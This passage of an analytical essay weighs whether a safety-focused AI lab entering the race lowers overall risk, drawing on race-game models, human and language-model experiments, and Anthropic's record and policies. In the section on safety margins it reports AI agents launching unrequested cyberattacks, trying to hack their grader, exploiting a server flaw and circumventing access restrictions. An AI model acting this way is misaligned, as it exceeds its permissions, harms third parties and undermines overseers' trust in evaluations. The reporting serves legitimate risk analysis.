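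An entrant could lengthen the wait past the point where the incumbents prefer to pause. If safety is 12 months behind and the entrant advances the frontier by two months of full-speed progress, it adds four months to the wait, because safety progresses at half that speed. The incumbents would then have to wait 16 months, and would no longer want to. A modest acceleration could therefore end the chance of a pause. The break-even formula leaves out this harm because it counts every lost month equally.

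A small entrant that stays behind the frontier does not have to do this. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind may race until it catches up while the leader slows down or waits, so a newcomer can join without accepting a permanent disadvantage. But the leader has to give up its lead, and it may refuse if the lead is large.

### Slowing down first

A leader may risk little by slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples, two firms are in the region where racing and pacing are both equilibria, and one has a small lead. If the leader slows until the other firm catches up, and that firm then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more.

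If the rival instead catches up and then slows down too, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, which is 7 percent more than it gets from racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to join in.

Only the leader can start a pause by example, since the hazard stays the same if a lab behind the frontier slows down. A careful entrant that wants to do this must first reach the front, and might push the frontier further from safety on the way.

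*Racing to Ruin* examines how rivals respond to a firm that stops for good. Once the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profits from further progress, each firm wants to stop if its rival does too. If rivals see a stop immediately, they also stop, so the race doesn't continue much past that point in any equilibrium. The argument extends to more than two firms because each firm that stops knows the others will see it.

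Cooperation breaks down when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If one firm stops, its rival may then gain ground for so long that stopping first is never worthwhile, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Learning sooner usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can do harm, because a firm that will soon know if its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to go first.

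Trust is the probability that a rival is a rational firm rather than one that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race forever. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A new lab with no record adds another firm that might never stop. If a firm is 90 percent sure that each rival is rational, it can be only 81 percent sure that two rivals both are and 73 percent sure that three all are, assuming independence. An entrant could reduce this problem by making its willingness to stop easy to check.

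### Hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that can hide new models until they release them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival responds. In the region where only the threat of a race keeps firms pacing, pacing can therefore survive only if the delay in noticing a cheat stays below some maximum.

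With the numbers used above (α at 40 percent, β at 20 percent, safety at half speed and a 25 percent discount rate), that limit is about 8 months when the hazard is 11 percent a year, 17 months at 12 percent and 4 years at 15 percent. Pacing fails below 10 percent however quickly firms release their models, and it can survive any delay above 20 percent. Secrecy matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

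These limits are probably too generous, because this version assumes that hidden models cause no harm until they are released. A lab's most dangerous systems may be internal, as in the takeoff models discussed earlier. The paper suggests that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR observe it. A careful entrant could offer this from the start, but a pause would also require its rivals to be observable.

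### Whether racing provokes racing

An entrant might make a pause less likely just by joining the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. They may conclude that they must race to avoid domination, or wrongly decide that mutual restraint is no longer possible. The belief that everybody will race could then become self-fulfilling.

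They build this case in steps from a prisoner's dilemma. They first lower the value of both sides racing because of the dangers, but this isn't enough to change the game. They then lower the value of racing alone, because a lead in AI may not give a country lasting dominance when rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or follow closely behind. This makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would have other benefits, which produces a stag hunt. This last step assumes that countries which refrain from racing would also cooperate effectively. The case would be stronger if the danger of catastrophe also lowered the value of racing alone, as it does in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

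The best reply is that rivals may already be racing and would continue whatever a newcomer does. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and joining might at least keep a worse competitor from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to, but they argue that no opponent is certain to race. They also argue that there was no true race to AGI in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many advanced models were openly available.

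That evidence concerns countries more than companies. A lab that joins several well-funded competitors may change their speed very little, and in Gan's calibrated race, competitors hardly react when one lab slows slightly. But some of those competitors now say they want to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Public support is easier to give than a binding commitment, but it makes it harder to assume a pause is impossible.

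The reply is strongest when the incumbents are very unlikely to pause without the entrant. In the earlier example, the two incumbents each have a 20 percent risk, and the entrant has an 8 percent risk and would join a pause if others did. A race among all three carries a 16 percent risk. If the incumbents had a 10 percent chance of pausing without the entrant, the overall risk was 18 percent, so entry helps even if it eliminates any chance of a pause. If they had a 30 percent chance, the risk was 14 percent, and entry helps only if the chance of a pause stays above 12.5 percent. If entry also adds 6 points to the risk of a race through acceleration, as in the break-even example, a race among all three carries a 22 percent risk. The entrant would then have to raise the chance of a pause from 30 percent to above about 36 percent.

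## A repeated race game played by people and language models

The models so far assume that developers choose their best option. People and language models have played a race game, which gives some evidence on whether players cut precautions when a rival gets ahead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced the game in *To regulate or not*.

### The rules

Two players develop AI over many rounds, each choosing a safe or unsafe move every round. A safe move costs c and advances the player one step, while an unsafe move costs nothing and advances the player u steps, where u is more than 1. The players split an income of b each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize, B, which players share if they finish together.

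A player who always moves unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one who moves unsafely half the time loses everything with probability p/2. An unsafe move may also be discovered, in which case the player earns nothing that round.

A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), leaves out detection. If b = 4, c = 1 and u = 1.5, a player then earns the following each round.

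| This player's move | Rival moves safely | Rival moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe move earns more than a safe one whatever the rival does, and it also advances the player further in the race. The only reason to play safe is the risk of losing everything later.

### When safe play survives

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

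Suppose the race is short, so that the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. If the race takes W rounds of safe work, two safe players each earn B/(2W) a round. Two unsafe players finish sooner, so each earns uB/(2W) a round if it avoids disaster. Safe play is therefore better for both if

p > 1 − 1/u

Safe play spreads only if it also earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe player wins nothing against an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. The condition is

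B/(2W) > (1 − p)(uB/W + uB/(2W)), so p > 1 − 1/(3u)

When u is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, both players would be better off if they both played safe, but unsafe play takes over.

With N teams, the threshold for safe play to spread becomes 1 − 1/(uNH), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

| Teams | Safe play is better for all above | Safe play spreads above |
|---|---|---|
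| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 4 | 33% | 92% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |

One unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team. If p is 80 percent, two teams should settle on safe play, but three should not.

A newcomer that always plays safe can have a similar effect. Extending the formula to two ordinary teams and one such newcomer gives a threshold of 85 percent, up from 78. When everybody is safe, the newcomer takes a third of the prize, so the other two have more to gain from playing unsafely.

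Safe play survives much more easily in a long race, where income earned during the race matters more than the prize. With the payoffs in the first table, players who copy their rival's last move hold out against unsafe players when p is above 25 percent. A 50 percent chance of detection in each round lowers that threshold to 17 percent. In a short race, detection makes almost no difference, because a player who is caught loses only one round's income and can still win the prize. An auditor who could only delay a lab's current sales would have the same problem.

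Han and colleagues also model a disaster that hits the safe rival. In a long race, if the rival loses everything too, the 25 percent threshold rises to 50 percent, because playing safe no longer protects a player. The thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe player who has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose.

They conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. However, they measure welfare only by the players' earnings, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm.

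### Teams with different numbers of rivals

In the original game, any player may face any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place players in networks where a few have many rivals and most have only a few. The players do not differ in skill.

Unsafe play becomes less common in short races on these networks. The drop nearly disappears if every player has the same number of rivals, or if each player's earnings are divided by their number of rivals. This suggests that the best-connected players matter because they earn more in total, so others copy them.

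A few committed players can then have a large effect. In long races, making the best-connected of about 1,000 players always play safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe. Short races needed more committed players, and giving them extra money or speed did not make up for having too few.

Other labs might therefore copy a careful lab if it is successful and competes with all of them. A new lab rarely starts in that position. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, most of which compete with all the others, so the original game may describe it better than a network of a thousand players.

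### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment that recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The main analysis covers 338 of them. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. Each race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Players earned the amounts in the first table, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. If they tied, each won 50.

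The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who lost faced no such risk.

Let p now be that maximum. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe expect 59 units each, and two who always play unsafe expect 68(1 − p). If only one is unsafe, it expects 121.6(1 − p) and its rival gets 5.4. Safe play is stable if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), and unsafe play is stable if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4. This gives three ranges:

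| Maximum risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.515 | Only unsafe play |
| About 0.515 to 0.921 | Either safe or unsafe play |
| Above about 0.921 | Only safe play |

In the middle range, which includes the 60 and 90 percent groups, the game is a stag hunt. At any maximum risk above 13 percent, both players would already be better off if both played safe.

These thresholds assume that a player makes the same move every time. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. So once players can also copy their rival's last move, always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe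 and then copy.

People responded much less to the risk than the theory predicts. After the first round, they moved unsafely 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the 60 and 90 percent groups. In a simulated population of players who strongly favour successful strategies, the figures for the 10, 60 and 90 percent groups are 99, 98 and 2 percent. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played.

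### How much being behind mattered

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next move. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player who had just moved safely would then move unsafely were 1.8 times as high if its rival had just moved unsafely.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players moved safely, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by 1.34, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. A player needs two unsafe moves to gain one step on a safe rival, so a full step is a fairly large gap.

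This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.11. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, so players who were behind became less likely to move unsafely again. A simpler analysis that assumed position had the same effect in all situations found no significant effect.

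The researchers turned to these questions after their planned tests found nothing, and they did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind. People's positions therefore partly reflected how they had already played, because unsafe moves put them ahead. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people respond to corner-cutting by cutting corners themselves, but only weak evidence that being behind makes them less careful.

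### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, unsafe moves made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's moves, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The figure was 56 percent for people and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

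The next table shows how often players moved unsafely at each level of risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

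Claude Opus 5 showed the clearest pattern, choosing the unsafe move almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices were closer to the theory's predictions than people's were.

Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, and people showed all of them. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its races, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied, and about half of its races fitted no pattern. Its average was close to the human one, but it responded much less to its rival's last move.

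Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the same model, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taker, the model moved unsafely more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because players who make more unsafe moves end up in the lead.

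Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of companies grew. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16 percent with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Wording also had a large effect: among models given descriptions ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking, unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher at the risk-seeking extreme than at the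 cautious one. The results may therefore reflect the prompts more than how an AI company would behave.

### Putting a number on the rivals' response

The rival-response term in the break-even formula contains s, the precautions rivals copy from the entrant, and c, the precautions they drop because of it. The human experiment can provide sample values for both, but these are purely illustrative, because using them requires assuming that correlations in an online game are causal and apply to firms.

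Suppose rivals move unsafely 56 percent of the time and have a 40 percent catastrophe probability, and that their risk is proportional to their share of unsafe moves. If an entrant pushes them all one step behind, the odds ratio of 1.34 raises that share to 63 percent and their risk to 45 percent, so c is about 5 points. In the original example, where the entrant has a 25 percent chance of winning, the break-even margin rises from 24 to 39 points. The highest risk the entrant could have and still break even falls from 22 to 7 percent.

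The entrant's good example could offset this. With an odds ratio of 1.8, a player who moves unsafely 63 percent of the time after a rival's unsafe move would do so only 48 percent of the time after a safe one. If the entrant lowered all its rivals' unsafe share from 56 to 48 percent, s would be about 6 points. With both effects, the break-even margin would be about 21 points, slightly lower than if rivals did not react at all. But rivals also watch each other, so one careful lab would probably influence them less than this.

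In the game, a player who always moves safely can never get ahead of its rival, because no move is slower than the safe one. A lab entering a real race could get ahead without cutting precautions if it had better researchers or more computing power.

Otherwise, the careful entrant is more likely to be the one that falls behind. If it starts with a 22 percent risk and reacts to being one step behind as participants did after two safe moves, its risk rises to about 27 percent. Its margin shrinks from 24 to 19 points, and the overall risk in the example rises from 40 to about 41 percent. If falling behind also halves its chance of winning, the overall risk reaches almost 44 percent, so its lower chance of winning adds more risk here than its loss of caution.

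The experiment also suggests that a careful lab should worry less about the gap than about what its rival is doing. When people had just moved safely while their rival moved unsafely, the rival's move made them more likely to move unsafely next, but the estimated effect of being further behind was close to zero.

### From players to firms

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2. Participants had no company to lose, no staff who might resign over safety, and no investors or regulators to answer to, and their choices could not harm anyone outside the pair. Some of these pressures make real firms more careful and others less, so it is hard to know which way the results are biased.

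A more basic problem is that the setback affected only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including those who came second. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, players could do well by staying just behind an unsafe rival, since they kept their earnings and faced no danger.

If a single draw decided whether both players lost everything, a player facing an unsafe rival would gain nothing by becoming safe. Unsafe play would then be stable at any risk below 1, and the threshold of 0.921 would disappear. The threshold would return if two unsafe players each added a separate risk of a shared disaster. In both cases, safe play would still be stable at risks above 0.515.

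Real labs can also cooperate in ways the game does not allow. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of such races assume the winner takes everything, and says that cooperation such as shared safety benchmarks and joint testing for dangerous behaviour could change the incentives.

The human experiment did not test entry either, since every race had two players throughout. A more relevant experiment would add a third player to some races at random, commit it to safe moves in half of those, and give it a random head start or handicap. Comparing the original two players' moves across these races would directly measure how they respond to a careful entrant.

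## Anthropic: a careful entrant's claim examined term by term

Nobody can run that experiment on real companies, but Anthropic's history offers some evidence on each term of the break-even formula. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021. Amodei, its chief executive, claimed in November 2026 that a company run on Anthropic's principles could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company.

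Amodei expects Anthropic to reduce risk mainly by changing how other companies behave, rather than by building safe AI before they build unsafe AI. As part of recruitment, he asks people who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them.

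When rivals react, entry breaks even if

wm + (1 − w)(s − c) ≥ av

Amodei's argument relies mostly on the precautions that rivals copy (s). He thinks other companies follow a leader more readily, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Moving into the lead therefore tends to raise the probability of winning (w) and the months of acceleration (a) along with s.

### Win probability

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has had a commercial lead, and says it has given up substantial parts of that lead many times for its mission.

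A lead today gives only a modest advantage if rivals are close. In Gan's calibrated race, a lab with a three-month lead wins about 38 percent of the time against two equal rivals and about 29 percent of the time against three.

The founders could not have counted on odds like these in 2021. If a start-up has a 5 percent chance of winning and its rivals carry a 40 percent risk, even a perfectly safe AI would lower the overall risk by only about 2 percentage points. The case for founding Anthropic therefore depended on the company accelerating the race very little or its rivals imitating it a lot. The case for carrying on is easier to make, because the company now has a better chance of winning and cannot undo the acceleration it has already caused.

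### Acceleration

Critics point to Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a METR report as evidence that this work has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. It adds that Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filing that Claude, the company's AI, writes over 90 percent of its own code. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning about self-improvement in public while telling prospective investors that it is a competitive advantage.

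Anthropic's doubling of speed may have cut the time left for everyone by less than half, because rivals might have reached the same pace soon anyway. Amodei says that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry. Suppose rivals would have doubled their speed four months after Anthropic. In those four months, Anthropic would make eight months of progress, measured at the old pace, and its rivals would make four. Covering that four-month lead would take only two months at the new pace, so Anthropic would bring advanced AI forward by about two months, or by more if rivals also learn from its methods.

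Fundraising can add to the acceleration. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential $30 trillion market while preparing to go public, and concludes that Amodei's worries, though probably genuine, are secondary to his commercial ambitions. The share sale speeds up the field to the extent that it raises money that would not otherwise have gone to another AI developer.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who was about to join the company, warns that anyone imagining a world without Anthropic must also imagine what its employees would be doing instead. Anthropic has added little speed if they would have been building AI at OpenAI or Google, and more if they would have been doing safety research at nonprofits or working in government. In the second case, the lost safety work also counts against Anthropic.

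Anthropic has also tried to slow down. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. It is also delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks and trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research.

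These steps differ greatly in how much time they add. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

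If a month of takeoff is worth 2 points of risk, four weeks are worth almost 2 points and three days about 0.2. A permanent 14-day wait could therefore make up for roughly a month of earlier acceleration, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and a rival that did not wait might reach the same milestones first. The pause in public releases need not slow Anthropic's internal research, though it gives rivals less to copy.

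### Safety margin

People who know the labs well think some are more cautious than others, but do not quantify the difference. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that some Western labs would be more responsible with dangerous AI than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. Carlsmith feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about that of some competitors, but he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks the company could play an important part in such a disaster.

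The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Neither estimate gives Anthropic's safety margin, since both would be consistent with its AI carrying a 15 percent risk and its rivals' AI carrying either 16 or 40 percent.

Anthropic's own assessment does not make the comparison either. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good test results less reassuring.

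Incidents during testing and internal use also offer some evidence. The most serious one Amodei describes happened at OpenAI, where a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described milder cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

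This record weakly supports a positive margin. The worst incident was a rival's, but a few incidents are not enough to tell whether the gap is 2 points or 20. Also, a company that looks harder for bad behaviour and publishes more of what it finds will seem less safe than one that does not.

Staff who can speak freely make it harder for a company to hide such problems. Saunders recalls that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign secret agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI began to undo this arrangement after it became public. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, but Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic too.

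Comparing the labs as they are today may also overstate m. Saunders reports that many or all of the people who argued inside OpenAI against releasing its most dangerous category of system have since left. If careful staff move from one lab to another, the first lab becomes less careful and the second more careful. Both changes widen the gap between the labs, but only the improvement at the second is a benefit.

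### What Anthropic promises if rivals do not pause

A lab's margin also depends on what it will do under pressure. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

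Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

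The current policy includes three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its own risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
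| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the second condition. The first two commitments could therefore soon matter.

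None of these commitments requires Anthropic to pause in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation that founders of careful labs usually have in mind. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second commitment resembles cooperation in a stag hunt, but it may not apply if even one competitor keeps its precautions secret.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the new policy abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side points out that early explanations of such policies discussed escape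 clauses and aimed mainly at government action. A commenter replies that it would be strange if a promise to delay "if needed" had meant "unless others are not delaying".

Whatever the original promise meant, rivals and the public now have less reason to count on Anthropic's margin surviving a close race.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is the entry question in reverse. Suppose only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic has a 25 percent chance of winning and a 10-point safety margin. Dropping out would then raise the risk by 2.5 points, before counting any slowdown. If each month of slowdown lowers the risk by 2 points, slowing takeoff by more than about five weeks would outweigh that increase, provided rivals did not become less careful. In Gan's race, where every lab adds its own danger, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent if one lab almost stops. Anthropic's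 claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is therefore plausible only if its safety advantage or its influence on others is large.

### Imitation and its opposite

The best evidence for Amodei's theory is the spread of policies like Anthropic's. GovAI reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, that 11 others have since adopted similar ones, and that these policies became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws matter because they can bind companies that would not have adopted such policies voluntarily.

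The effect of these frameworks on safety is harder to judge. Saunders was at OpenAI when it discussed its own, the Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be in its most dangerous category. After Saunders and several colleagues objected, the company committed not to release such a system unless it could reduce the risk. Anthropic may have encouraged OpenAI to write a framework, but OpenAI's own staff supplied one of the framework's most important provisions. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments Anthropic adopted in 2026.

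A more recent example is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 and called on governments to require them elsewhere. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to do similar work. The timing is consistent with a race to the top, but OpenAI might have brought in assessors anyway, because it had just had a serious incident of its own and the White House accord had since recommended similar steps.

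Suppose Anthropic has a 25 percent chance of winning and a 10-point safety margin, and its acceleration of the race adds 6 points of risk. To offset that risk, its rivals must become 4.7 points safer on balance. A published framework and a few outside evaluators could conceivably achieve that, but only if they change what companies do when safety requires sacrifices.

Anthropic's influence on legislation could do more good than voluntary imitation, or more harm. The Future of Life Institute says the company refused to support a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators removed key provisions, and that experts have criticised a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill for weakening state rules. If Anthropic's lobbying leaves other developers with weaker rules, the lost protection should be counted in c.

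On the other side, Amodei now proposes legislation with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

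If the rule delayed the end of takeoff by four months, it would be worth about 8 points at 2 points a month. Anthropic would have to make such a rule 75 percentage points more likely to offset 6 points of acceleration. An increase of 25 percentage points would offset only one month of takeoff, although stricter rules would be worth more. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

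### Judgments of the overall effect

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He counts its contribution to racing, shorter timelines and risky deployment as real harms, but weighs them against things a frontier company is well placed to do, such as studying alignment in the most capable models and publishing the results, showing the public dangerous model behaviour, and supporting suitable regulation. When he pictures the current situation without Anthropic, it seems worse to him.

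He does not estimate the size of either side. He is wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost, so the benefits he relies on are mostly ones that would cost Anthropic little. His case therefore depends more on s in the formula than on a large m.

Carlsmith accepts only one justification for building superintelligence at the current level of risk, which is that somebody else might build it anyway. He does not think that medical or economic benefits justify it, and he supports efforts to prevent anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

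One commenter asked Carlsmith what would make that the right choice, and quoted an interview in which Karnofsky gave a personal answer. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. A public announcement might lead governments to act or other companies to stop, but rivals might dismiss it and carry on. The test is sensible, but outsiders can't use it to tell in advance when Anthropic would stop.

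Saunders would also require a company in this position to write down in advance the conditions under which it would leave the race, and to check regularly whether the race is as close as it thinks. A small expected benefit would not be enough to justify imposing a serious risk on other people, because the company's calculation could easily be wrong. Saunders suggests that benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough. Only a lab that causes very little acceleration could meet that standard. A lab whose entry adds 6 points of risk would have to remove 60, which is impossible if the risk was 40 percent to begin with.

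Financial interests also make insiders' judgments harder to trust. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, and acknowledges that staff who own shares lose money when they choose safety over profit. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the shares barely affect his decisions, and that colleagues and social pressure probably bias him more. Either bias would tend to make m and s look larger to insiders.

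### Critics of the strategy

Many critics think Anthropic's reputation for safety makes the race worse. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI first. Its signatories include the AI researcher Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as founders of other AI companies. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

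The criticism about branding affects the formula directly, because Anthropic's reputation for responsibility increases the acceleration if it attracts people who would otherwise have avoided the AI industry, but not if they would have joined OpenAI instead. A company's failure to do what it says is weaker evidence of net harm, since it can fall short of its principles and still be safer than whoever would have replaced it.

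Some of the concern comes from inside Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, a researcher resigned in September 2026 with that warning, and important staff who stayed publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

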